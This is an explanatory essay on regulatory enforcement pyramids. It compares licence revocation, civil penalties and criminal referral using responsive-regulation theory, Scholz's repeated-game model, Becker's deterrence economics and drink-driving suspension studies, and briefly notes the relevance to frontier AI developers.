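# Licence revocation, civil penalties and criminal referral as an enforcement pyramid

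## Licences and the sanctions behind them

An enforcement pyramid is a graded set of sanctions. A regulator often uses the mild ones at the base and rarely uses the severe ones at the top. The American agencies that oversee nuclear plants, medicines and pollution all have some version of it. An inspector who finds a fault usually begins with advice or a letter. If that fails, the agency can bind the firm to a settlement, fine it, suspend its operations or withdraw its licence. It can also ask prosecutors to consider criminal charges. Scholars disagree about which sanctions make firms comply, and the disagreement now bears on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any answer has to start with the licence, because a regulator can suspend or revoke only a licence it has granted.

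### What a licence is in law

A licence is any official permission without which an activity is unlawful, whatever it is called. The American *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, has a similarly broad definition. It includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and any "other form of permission".

The legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016) define permits more tightly in *The Permit Power Revisited*. An agency grants a permit at its own discretion, under a statutory power that courts can review, to allow something the statute would otherwise prohibit. Permits therefore fall between exemptions, which remove the need for permission, and outright prohibitions.

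Within that middle ground, an activity may be lawful or unlawful by default. Under a specific permit, it is unlawful until the agency approves it, as with a cross-border oil pipeline, where the application may run to thousands of pages. Under a general permit, it is lawful until the agency withdraws approval. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, lets anyone fill certain wetlands without filing paperwork, as Biber and Ruhl describe in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. A general permit can look much like an exemption to a firm, but even a licence this light gives the agency an approval it can withdraw or restrict for good cause, whereas it cannot remove a single project from an exemption.

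### Why a licence gives more hold than a prohibition

An ordinary prohibition, such as the ban on fraud, applies to everyone, and officials must find and prove each violation. The offender can carry on in the meantime unless a court grants an injunction. A licence shifts much of the burden from the state to the firm.

A firm must continue to qualify for its licence after receiving it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can revoke a licence if it learns of facts that would have led it to refuse the application, according to the NRC's summary of its powers under the Atomic Energy Act. The firm need not have committed a new offence. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Overview* states that the commission can also issue orders when nobody has broken a rule, if it sees a danger to public health or safety.

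The firm must also allow inspections. Nuclear licensees must keep the records that the commission prescribes and produce them for inspection. Biber and Ruhl note that agencies in general can include demands for information and performance conditions in a permit. A licensee that turns inspectors away risks losing its licence, whereas a suspect under the ordinary criminal law can usually insist on a warrant.

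The regulator can also stop the activity without a trial. An NRC order normally takes effect once the licensee has had 30 days to ask for a hearing, but the commission can make it effective at once when public health or safety requires. An order that halts or restricts an activity because of imminent danger, often before any hearing, is called an emergency order. The draft policy that the NRC's chairman, Wright, approved in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* describes two situations that can justify an immediate shutdown: a violation so serious that the public no longer has adequate protection, and a breakdown of the firm's controls that puts its ability to provide that protection in doubt. The agency may also let a plant keep running in breach of a rule if the breach adds little risk.

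Licensing makes it harder for new firms to enter a market. Much of the expense is fixed, so it burdens small firms most, while incumbents find renewal comparatively easy.

### The steps

**Advice** is an inspector's explanation of what the rules require and how to meet them. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, the Australian criminologist Braithwaite (1993) counted the polite letter among the most effective and widely used enforcement techniques. He also observed that a letter that causes deep shame in a Japanese company may go unanswered in an American one. When his team asked 165 Australian nursing-home inspectors and 26 programme managers how often they used each tactic, they reported using praise and encouragement most and threats and sanctions least. Because the survey covers a single industry and relies on regulators' descriptions of their own habits, it is better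 evidence of what they do than of what works.

**A warning letter** or **notice of violation** puts the fault on record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, sends warning letters to obtain voluntary correction before it starts enforcement, under its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024). The manual's 2008 edition called such a letter "informal and advisory" and said it did not commit the agency to further action. Outside a few defined areas, the law did not require the agency to send one. A firm may therefore face enforcement without a prior warning. The NRC's notice of violation is more formal. It identifies the requirement and how the firm broke it, and normally calls for a written reply.

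A **consent order** is a binding settlement between an agency and a firm that commits the firm to set duties, such as installing pollution controls. When a court enters the settlement, it becomes a **consent decree**. The firm has to meet every term but does not have to admit that it broke the law, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information on Enforcement*. Many settlements include a fine, so placing the consent order below the civil penalty in the pyramid is partly a convention.

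A **civil penalty** is a fine imposed without a criminal conviction. In pollution cases liability is strict, so a firm is liable even if the violation was accidental. The EPA sets the fine to recover whatever the firm gained by not complying, and adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation. Unless it exercises special discretion, the NRC can choose only no penalty, a base amount or twice the base amount, depending partly on the firm's record and how promptly the firm corrected the problem.

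Two Supreme Court decisions have complicated the question of who has the final say on a civil penalty. In 2024 the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Constitution entitles the defendant to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) penalties in June 2026 because a firm owes nothing until the Department of Justice has won a fresh jury trial. Enforcement can also be slow. In the FCC case, news reports exposed the phone companies' handling of location data in 2018, the agency issued its penalties in 2024, and the litigation lasted two more years.

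**Suspension** is a temporary ban on some or all of the licensed activity. **Revocation** is the permanent withdrawal of the licence. **Criminal referral** is an agency's request that prosecutors consider charges.

The table compares the steps as American federal agencies use them. The 30-day periods are the NRC's.

| Step | Who decides | Grounds and standard of proof | How fast it bites | Who bears the cost |
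|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Inspector | None | At once, but without legal force | Managers, in time |
| Warning letter or notice of violation | Agency staff | An apparent violation, in the agency's judgement | On receipt; a reply normally follows | Managers; shareholders if publicity hurts the firm |
| Consent order or decree | Agency and firm; a judge enters a decree | The firm's agreement, often without admission | After negotiation, on the agreed timetable | Shareholders, through compliance spending |
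| Civil penalty | Agency or court, depending on the statute | A violation, more likely than not; often no intent | 30 days to pay or contest; years if litigated | Shareholders; workers if the fine is crippling |
| Suspension | Agency | A violation or a safety hazard, more likely than not | At once in an emergency, otherwise after 30 days | Shareholders, then customers and workers |
| Revocation | Agency, after a hearing if the firm asks | A violation, or facts that would have barred the licence, more likely than not | As for suspension; longer with a hearing | Shareholders, customers and workers |
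| Criminal referral | Agency refers, prosecutors charge, a court convicts | For conviction: guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually with knowledge or intent | Slowly; punishment waits for a plea or verdict | Convicted managers; shareholders if the firm pays |

The table shows two ways in which the sanctions do not escalate smoothly. First, the standard of proof does not rise from a civil penalty to revocation. An agency that can show a violation on the balance of the evidence has met the standard for both a modest fine and closing the business, and it refrains from closure mostly because of policy and the likely consequences. Second, heavier sanctions harm more people besides the offender. In Braithwaite's example, revoking a nursing home's licence protects residents from a bad operator, but the move to another home can damage their health. He reports that Australian regulators therefore made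 failing operators bear the loss without moving the residents, by forcing them to sell the home as a going concern under threat of a revocation that would have destroyed most of its value.

### Prosecution as a separate track

Criminal referral comes last in the table because prison is the gravest outcome, but it can happen before the other sanctions. The regulator does not control what follows a referral. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Attorney General seeks fines or imprisonment for crimes, and the NRC can only pass on its findings. Prosecutors may decline the case, or may have opened their own before the agency has even sent a letter.

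The Justice Department's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* assumes this kind of overlap. Its attorneys should consider criminal, civil and administrative remedies from the moment a case arrives. Civil attorneys who think an individual should be criminally investigated should refer the matter promptly, whatever stage the civil case has reached. Likewise, prosecutors who drop a case against someone because they cannot prove intent should discuss the remaining options with their civil colleagues. The document also reminds attorneys of their ethical duty not to use criminal powers unfairly to extract larger civil payments, which limits how openly the government can use the threat of prosecution in negotiations.

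A case often moves to the criminal track because of the kind of conduct involved. An article in the National Law Review on the EPA's policy for parallel proceedings lists falsified data, concealed evidence and other deception among the findings that warrant criminal review. The EPA can thus refer a first offender who forges a monitoring report straight to criminal investigators. The policy also lists chronic violation despite earlier enforcement, and in those cases the criminal track does act as the top of the pyramid.

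In a notice issued under an executive order against overcriminalisation, the EPA (2025) tells staff to weigh several factors before they refer a case, including the harm done or risked, the potential gain, and any evidence that the suspect knew the conduct was unlawful. It also tells them to consider whether the suspect had specialised knowledge or held a licence in the industry, so holding a licence can count towards referral.

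This separation is not universal. The OECD's *Criterion 4. Responsive regulation*, part of a toolkit for inspectorates, notes that regulators in some countries can bring prosecutions themselves. For those regulators, prosecution is one more step in the same series.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

Sanctions prevent violations through deterrence, which works by fear, and incapacitation, which makes the offender unable to carry on, whether or not anyone is afraid. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish specific deterrence, which discourages the punished firm from offending again, from general deterrence, which discourages everyone else. In Braithwaite's example of a drug dealer, deterrence has failed if the dealer thinks the profits are worth a year in prison, and incapacitation has failed if he keeps running the business from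 his cell.

Braithwaite draws on the law professor John Coffee to explain why fines can fail to deter. Suppose a violation brings a gain *G* and the authorities detect and prove it with probability *p*. A firm that just weighs costs against benefits will comply only if the expected fine exceeds the gain, so the fine must be larger than *G*/*p*. If the gain is $10 million and the chance of being caught is one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $1 billion. A fine that large may bankrupt the firm and put its workers out of work, so the state hesitates to impose it. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. One way out is incapacitation, by jailing the executives or threatening the licence until the owner sells.

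Incapacitation also works on firms that threats do not deter. Braithwaite thought that incompetence caused more violations than calculation did, and a larger penalty does not give an untrained administrator the skills to run a nursing home. In *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, Thomas (2019) argued against the long-held view among legal writers that incapacitation is irrelevant to companies because they cannot be imprisoned. Diamantis (2019), replying in *Corporate Incapacitation*, credited Thomas with showing that the law can disable a company without physical restraint. Revocation does this by ending the licensed activity, while debarment, also called exclusion, bans a person or firm from an industry, from public contracts or from public payment. Managers of a firm that has lost its licence can work for another one unless a ban covers them personally.

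In practice, the direct effect of closing a plant is hard to separate from its deterrent effect on others. When a regulator closes a plant, violations there stop because it is no longer operating, which does not by itself show that the closure deterred anyone else.

### What is in dispute

In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion, then escalates or relents according to how the firm behaves. The OECD toolkit asserts that strong evidence favours this approach over punishing every violation alike. It is harder to tell whether escalation itself changes conduct or whether most firms would have complied after the first letter anyway.

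A second disagreement is about which sanction makes the upper steps of the pyramid a deterrent. Some emphasise loss of the licence, because it ends the business, while others emphasise prison, because managers cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Interviews with executives seem to support the case for prison, but Braithwaite doubted that they prove much. He argued that people who are asked what they fear name the worst thing that could happen to them, so insider traders would talk about execution instead if they faced it.

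A regulator may also be unable to use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. The OECD toolkit expects an agency that has only very severe sanctions, such as closure, to use them very rarely because of the economic damage and political backlash. Milder steps are meant to solve that problem, but they work partly because harsher ones can follow. A firm that supplies something its customers cannot do without may conclude that nobody will ever close it. Revocation is then no longer a credible threat, meaning a sanction that the firm believes the regulator can and will use, and the firm can more easily ignore a warning letter from the same regulator.

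## The case for starting with persuasion and escalating

Regulators and academics argued for years over whether firms obey the law because they fear punishment or because officials persuade them. Most regulators favoured persuasion, and most academics favoured punishment. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought this debate unproductive and asked instead when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. They argued that it should start with persuasion and decide whether to escalate based on how the firm behaves.

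### Two pyramids

Braithwaite had already proposed the enforcement pyramid in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), his study of 39 coal-mine disasters. The example in the 1992 book has six steps: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this series might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes but not banking, and they cared more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular sanctions.

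Prosecution comes below licence revocation in this order, although prison is the graver outcome for a manager, because the steps work on different motives. Persuasion appeals to a firm's sense of responsibility, while fines and prosecution appeal to its self-interest. Revocation is for a firm that responds to neither, either because its owner would rather close than take orders or because the offence is so lucrative that no penalty outweighs it. Ayres and Braithwaite put revocation at the top because it can incapacitate such a firm. Their ordering does not settle whether managers fear revocation more than prison.

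A separate pyramid of regulatory strategies applies to a whole industry. At its base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the government can require each firm to write its own rules, which an agency approves and then enforces when the firm does not. Ayres and Braithwaite call this enforced self-regulation. At the next level, the government writes the rules and can choose whether to punish a violation. At the top, it must punish every violation. The threat of a stricter regime gives a trade association a reason to discipline its members, since one firm's misconduct could bring tighter rules on all of them.

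An agency can play these games at several levels at once. It might oppose a trade association that is resisting a new rule, cooperate with a member company that supports the rule, and prosecute the manager of one of that company's plants.

### Why punishing first breeds resistance

Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. But Ayres and Braithwaite's main objection to punishing first is about why people comply, and it rests on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He watched nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, managers said that the law required it or that the inspector was right about what residents needed.

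In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite describes executives as having both a profit-maximising and a law-abiding self, either of which may prevail on a given day. An inspector who treats a conscientious manager as a crook insults the manager and gives them a reason to fight. One nursing-home administrator complained that an agency's nurses "always assume the worst". The resentment spreads as firms share legal tactics and look for loopholes. The government closes the loopholes with more detailed rules, and inspectors end up recording simple, visible violations while missing the underlying hazard.

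Psychological experiments give some support to starting with persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a review of more than 50 studies of how inducements such as rewards, deadlines and surveillance affect people's own motivation. People who felt controlled by an inducement were often less motivated after it ended. Much of the related work they cite used children and college students, so the findings may not apply to a company facing an inspector.

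Persuasion also helps inspectors get information. On most of the nursing-home inspections that Braithwaite's team knew of in the United States and Australia, a member of staff gave the inspectors a useful tip-off. Confrontational inspectors hear less, which makes it harder for them to punish anyone later. But staff have little reason to talk to an agency that never punishes, because they talk partly to avoid blame themselves.

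### The repeated game between firm and regulator

Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would always try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat against the evaders was convincing. These figures were an administrator's impressions, but they raise the question of why the large middle group does not exploit a friendly regulator. The political scientist Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, set out to explain this without assuming that firms are public-spirited.

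In each round of Scholz's game, the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the agency chooses whether to be flexible or to enforce every rule to the letter. He drew the payoffs from two Californian pollution cases. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on changes to production that cut emissions by an estimated 100 tons a year and cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year. In the other, the two sides fought, and the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. It cut emissions by 75 tons at best and probably cost the firm more than $3 million a year.

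Cooperation was better for both sides, but each could do better still by cheating. In Scholz's example, the firm could exaggerate its results and spend only $1 million, or the agency could accept the firm's voluntary changes and then demand the scrubber anyway, bringing the firm's total cost to $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Two players who meet only once will probably cheat.

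Repetition changes the calculation if the agency plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the firm's previous move. Let *T* be the firm's payoff from cheating a trusting agency, *R* its payoff when both cooperate, and *P* its payoff when it cheats and suffers the sanction. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one. The weight is low if the firm discounts future money heavily or doubts that there will be another round.

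Complying for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *w*). Cheating for ever brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). The firm does at least as well by complying when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is the firm's gain from cheating today, and the denominator is the amount a cheat loses to the sanction in each later round. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A harsher sanction, *P* = −5, lowers it to 2/10, or 0.2, so even a fairly short-sighted firm will comply.

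Scholz's pollution example also has a threshold of 0.5. He estimated the weight for an average industrial company at about 0.8, based on a 20 per cent cost of capital, so most such firms should comply. A firm close to bankruptcy might not, because it may not survive to the next round. Ayres and Braithwaite concede a similar exception for one-off offenders, such as someone who cheats customs in a foreign country.

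The formula assumes that the sanction lasts as long as the cheating. If the regulator instead punishes for one year and forgives as soon as the firm complies, the firm can cheat one year, comply under punishment the next and then cheat again. If a year of complying under punishment is worth 0 to the firm, steady compliance is the better choice only when *w* is above (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or about 0.67. A firm with a weight of 0.6 would comply if sanctions lasted but cheat every other year if the regulator forgave immediately. Escalation deters this pattern because the second offence brings a heavier sanction than the first.

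Scholz also assumes that the firm knows the outcome of any legal proceedings by the end of the round. If the firm can cheat for four rounds before the sanction begins, the threshold rises, by the same algebra, from 0.5 to about 0.84 for the mild sanction and from 0.2 to about 0.67 for the harsh one. On these numbers, a harsh sanction that begins after four rounds deters less than a mild one that begins after one.

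Raising everyone's penalties equally does not help either. In Scholz's fuller model, what matters is how much better cooperative firms fare than evasive ones. In one of his examples, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.24 when an evasive firm under strict enforcement expects $1,000 in sanctions and a cooperative firm under flexible enforcement expects $400. In another, the threshold rises to 0.92 when cooperation becomes $150 more expensive, so a regulator that asks too much of cooperative firms can lose their cooperation.

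### Why a severe top lets most cases end in talk

Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that the more severe an agency's heaviest sanction, the less often the agency would need to punish. A firm that can see that continued refusal will bring harsher sanctions has a reason to settle early. The idea came partly from a survey of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, yet one commentator called its method "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns". They acknowledged that the survey could not measure whether these agencies obtained better compliance. An agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it.

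Firms' beliefs about a regulator can matter more than its actual powers. The legal scholar Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors exaggerated how bad going to court would be, even though their prosecutions ended in trivial fines. A bluff like this can work for years, until a firm willing to go to court tests it.

A severe sanction deters less when the regulator is seldom willing to use it. Suppose the regulator imposes the harsh sanction, *P* = −5, with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the cheating unpunished. The expected loss from the sanction drops from 10 a round to 10*q*, and the threshold becomes 0.2/*q*. When *q* is below 0.4, the harsh sanction deters less than the mild sanction does when it is certain. When *q* is 0.2 or below, the harsh sanction deters no firm, because the threshold is at least 1 and every firm's weight on the future is below 1.

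Adding a milder sanction below the harsh one solves much of this problem. The table gives the threshold, which is the weight on the future at which compliance becomes worthwhile. If the regulator always imposes at least the mild sanction and moves to the harsh one with probability *q*, the threshold is 2/(4 + 6*q*). For the mild sanction alone, it is 0.50.

| Chance of using the harsh sanction | Harsh sanction alone | Mild sanction certain, harsh sanction possible |
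|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 (no firm complies) | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 (no firm complies) | 0.43 |

An agency that can only revoke licences is in the middle column, usually near the bottom, because it can hardly take a television station off the air for a minor breach. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warning letter a "broken pyramid", arguably worse than one with no formal sanctions.

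Intermediate steps also help when the two sides misread each other. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, notes that a regulator may take an honest mistake for defiance. The two sides can restore cooperation sooner after a small penalty than after a large one. A real firm also has to guess which of several sanctions it might face, whereas *q* is a known number in the table. Ayres and Braithwaite consider that uncertainty a bargaining advantage for the regulator.

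### Firms with mixed motives

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) doubt that firms respond to regulators as much as the theory requires. Competition or the culture of an industry may shape a firm's conduct far more than an inspector does. If research shows that firms that ignore advice cause most of a problem, then trying advice on each of them wastes time, and the regulator should start higher up the pyramid. Scott describes one way of sorting firms: advice for those committed to obeying the law, credible threats for those that calculate whether to comply, and loss of the licence for those too incompetent to comply.

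Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this. A regulator often cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with. The same company can look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, sometimes because the regulator is dealing with a different manager. If the regulator mistakes a willing firm for a cheat, it provokes the resistance it wanted to avoid. Baldwin and Black make their claim chiefly for cases where the analysis takes little effort, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. A long inspection record makes a firm easy to classify, but a newcomer has no record.

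Baldwin and Black's complaint about detection is harder to answer. A regulator can respond only to violations it finds, and the theory offers little guidance on finding them. In English sea fishing, inspectors could check only a small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system relied on fishermen's own catch reports, and nobody could establish how many violations went undetected. Tip-offs help in nursing homes, but a fishing crew that shares the profit from an illegal catch has less reason to inform. In the formula above, poor detection does the same harm as reluctance to punish, because both reduce *q*.

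### Risks too grave for a slow climb

Baldwin and Black also argue that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to use the upper steps immediately. John Braithwaite's website describes starting low as a presumption, which implies that a regulator can depart from it. But the presumption holds until milder strategies fail, and with some hazards a single failure is a disaster. Baldwin and Black mention a counter-argument from research on the Australian tax office that persuasion should come first where possible because it preserves the sense of fairness behind voluntary compliance. This is sound advice for tax collection because the tax office can recover the money later.

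A regulator can use an emergency order to halt a dangerous operation without making any finding of blame or punishing the firm. It can then start by persuading the firm to fix the fault, and penalise it only if it refuses.

Moving back down the pyramid is also difficult, because punishment can sour the relationship that persuasion depends on. As a partial remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest rewarding a firm for cooperating in its own punishment. As in a plea bargain, a firm that accepts a short, painful sanction avoids a longer one. This cannot work at the top of the pyramid because revocation is permanent, so a regulator that wants to leave room for forgiveness has to offer it at suspension or earlier.

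### Laws that business does not respect

Escalation works less well when firms think the rule does not deserve obedience. The legal scholar Christine Parker called this problem a compliance trap in her work on Australian competition law. If business and politicians do not regard an offence as morally serious, heavy sanctions seem unfair and bring a backlash against the regulator. Light sanctions avoid the backlash, but firms learn to treat them as a business expense.

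Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, proposes that tit for tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches the morality of the people it governs. Those people need to support the law's content, accept the legislator's authority and agree with the law's criteria for guilt. Gezelius presents this as a hypothesis, based partly on ethnographic studies, and concludes that regulators need institutions that can bring law and morality closer together.

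Scholz suggests reserving criminal sanctions for egregious cases and using non-criminal penalties in proportion to the harm where blame is controversial. That would soften the backlash, but it would not persuade anyone that the offence is serious, and neither would escalating to a harsher penalty.

### What agencies took from the theory

Agencies adopted the pyramid much more readily than the rest of responsive regulation. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it appealed to officials because it gave theoretical support for the professional autonomy they already wanted. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical improvement when the prevailing tendency was to keep politics out of economic regulation. In Mascini's view, the pyramid's appeal led to neglect of the normative questions that had been central for Ayres and Braithwaite.

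One of those questions was who would oversee a regulator with so much discretion. When the same inspector deals with the same firm year after year, both cooperation and corruption grow. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety, for example, a union representative could accompany the inspector and take the employer to court if the inspector did not. Adopting the pyramid without tripartism gives an agency this discretion without the group's oversight.

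Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, listed dozens of bodies that have applied the theory or parts of it, including Australia's regulators of nuclear safety and medicines. They did not evaluate the results and found it hard to tell which agencies had put the principles into practice and which had only endorsed them. On his website, John Braithwaite now puts flexible listening ahead of the pyramid and warns that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. This answers Mascini's objection to the content of the theory, but not his objection to how agencies have used it.

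Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, considers the pyramid incomplete for another reason. Its sanctions bring firms up to the legal minimum but give them little reason to go further. Kolieb proposes a "regulatory diamond", which combines the enforcement of minimum standards with "aspirational regulation".

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued that rewards are less useful in regulation than in markets. A firm in a competitive market has to keep up with its rivals to earn its reward. A regulator's power is mostly not open to competition, so firms are more inclined to game whatever criteria it sets. He has nevertheless placed a pyramid of supports beside the pyramid of sanctions, so that regulators can build on what firms do well and leading firms can help those behind them improve. This includes much of what Kolieb wanted to add.

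### Unequal treatment

A responsive regulator may fine one firm and advise another that committed the same violation. Lawyers object that this breaches the principle that laws apply generally, and that outsiders cannot see how the regulator chose. Scott would address both objections by making regulators publish their enforcement policies, practices and activities. Britain moved in this direction in 1998 with the Enforcement Concordat, whose signatories promised openness, proportionality and consistency. Parliament later gave responsive enforcement a statutory basis. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted appeals to independent courts, legal limits on the maximum sanction for each offence, and oversight by elected representatives.

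Publication deals better with secrecy than with inequality. Treating firms differently is defensible when the difference follows from what each firm did after the inspector found the violation, just as a judge may consider an offender's record. It is much harder to defend when the difference follows from one firm's friendship with the inspector, and readers cannot always tell from a published policy which reason applied. Publication can also undermine the "image of invincibility" that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to project, because firms can read the enforcement record and count how many licences the regulator has revoked.

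## The case that losing the licence deters most

A firm that counts a regulator's past revocations is estimating its own chance of losing its licence. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists the standard way to combine that chance with the size of the loss. The expected sanction is the probability of punishment, *p*, multiplied by its cost to the offender, *f*. The deterrence trap uses the same calculation. Becker expressed every punishment in money so that he could compare different kinds. The cost of a prison term, for example, is the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he puts on his lost freedom.

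A firm that loses its licence loses all the profit it would have made from the licensed activity. For a firm with one line of business, that is nearly everything it has. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) cites a 1995 article by Thomas Linzey, who thought that revoking a corporation's charter, which ends its legal existence, might be the only effective deterrent for corporate polluters.

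### Capped fines

A statute that sets a maximum fine limits *f* however much the firm stood to gain. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The court fined it $500,000, or about $18 for each of its 28,000 American employees. *Statement by Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson* (2002) called the sentence "the maximum permissible by statute". The Southeast Missourian's *Jurors convict Andersen firm of obstruction* reported an exception to the cap, under which the court could have fined the firm up to twice any gain or damage it found the offence had caused.

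If a firm has a 50 per cent chance of conviction, a penalty capped at $500,000 deters only violations worth less than $250,000 to the firm. A 1 per cent chance of a suspension that costs the firm $50 million has an expected cost of $500,000, so it deters violations worth up to twice as much.

Larger fines might still deter less than losing the licence. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. But investors may have expected the fine and marked the shares down earlier, so a steady price on the day is weak evidence that the fine was too small. In workplace-safety research, Scholz reports that American plants became safer after inspectors penalised them, though the size of the penalty hardly mattered. He thinks the penalties worked by drawing managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked. If so, a penalty need not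 be ruinous to work, which weakens the case for relying on the licence. But these fines were tiny, so they are a poor guide to what a severe sanction would do.

Severity and likelihood also affect offenders differently, even when the expected cost is the same, as it is for a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million. Becker showed that a cautious offender fears the larger, less likely loss more, while one who enjoys risk fears the smaller, more likely loss more. The studies he cited, on seven serious crimes such as robbery and car theft, usually found that likelihood had the larger effect. A rare but ruinous sanction would therefore work better on company managers than on car thieves only if the managers are more cautious. That is plausible, but those studies did not test it.

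### Harm larger than the firm

Fines and damages work worst against the largest harms, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a firm with assets *y* that could cause a larger harm *h*. The firm can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *a*(*x*). The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *a*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral firm instead minimises *x* + *a*(*x*)*y*, because it can lose no more than its assets. It therefore spends too little on care and, if its assets are low enough, nothing at all.

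Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Suppose the cost is $5 billion and a safety upgrade would cut the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The upgrade is worth $25 million to society but only $500,000 to the utility, which will refuse to pay $1 million for it. The utility may also build a plant it would never have built if it had to cover the whole risk.

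Shareholders with limited liability can lose only the value of their shares, whether creditors seize the firm or a regulator closes it, so the threat of revocation is subject to the same limit. Its advantage is that a regulator can stop operations after an inspection, before the accident that would give rise to damages. If the utility has a one in a thousand chance of an accident each year, its expected liability is $100,000. If an inspector has a one in five chance of finding the fault, and the shutdown that follows costs $5 million, the expected sanction is $1 million. The shutdown is the smaller loss but deters more because it is far more likely, and it also prevents the accident.

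Among the other remedies Shavell considered was compulsory liability insurance, which makes a firm pay for the risk it creates but improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise, a utility with a $1 billion policy may neglect staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at stake. A minimum asset requirement is cruder. It could bar a chemical company for being unable to afford the worst accident, even if the company could easily afford the expected cost of accidents, perhaps $100,000. Shavell (2005) returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, treating them as conditions a firm must meet before taking part in a harmful activity. A regulator can write both into a licence and stop the activity if the cover lapses.

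A licence can also make safety measures a precondition of operating. Shavell noted that this works only as well as the regulator's rules, and that a firm which follows them still does not pay for the risk that remains. Prison, his last remedy, can deter people who have no more money to lose, but it is expensive for society to impose.

Requiring approval before sale is also useful when nobody yet knows what harm a product might do. Scholz points out that firms usually discover an innovation's profits long before its dangers. Research into those dangers helps everyone, so each firm does too little of it. The FDA's approval process gives drug companies a reason to do this research before they can sell a drug.

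### The speed of a suspension

A regulator can suspend a licence without waiting for a trial or proving anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence that this speed matters comes from drink-driving. Some American state laws suspend a driver's licence before conviction, while others do so only afterwards. *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (2007) compared the two in 46 states, using monthly data on fatal crashes from 1976 to 2002 and controlling for other drink-driving measures. Suspension before conviction cut involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5 per cent, saving an estimated 800 or more lives a year, while suspension after conviction had no discernible effect.

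The reduction was similar among drivers under the legal alcohol limit and those far above it. This suggests that the laws worked mostly through deterrence, since police would have had little reason to take drivers under the limit off the road. The researchers credited the speed of the sanction. Its certainty may also have contributed, because a suspension that does not depend on a conviction reaches drivers who would have won in court or bargained the charge down.

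Other studies support the finding. *Fatal crash involvement and laws against alcohol-impaired driving* estimated that administrative suspension reduced drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by about 9 per cent during the hours when drink-driving was most common. *Alcohol control policies and motor vehicle fatalities*, which covered 48 states from 1982 to 1988, comes closer to comparing licence loss with punishment by a court. It examined policies including mandatory minimum penalties and bans on plea bargaining, and found that a one-year administrative suspension and the tax on beer were the most effective.

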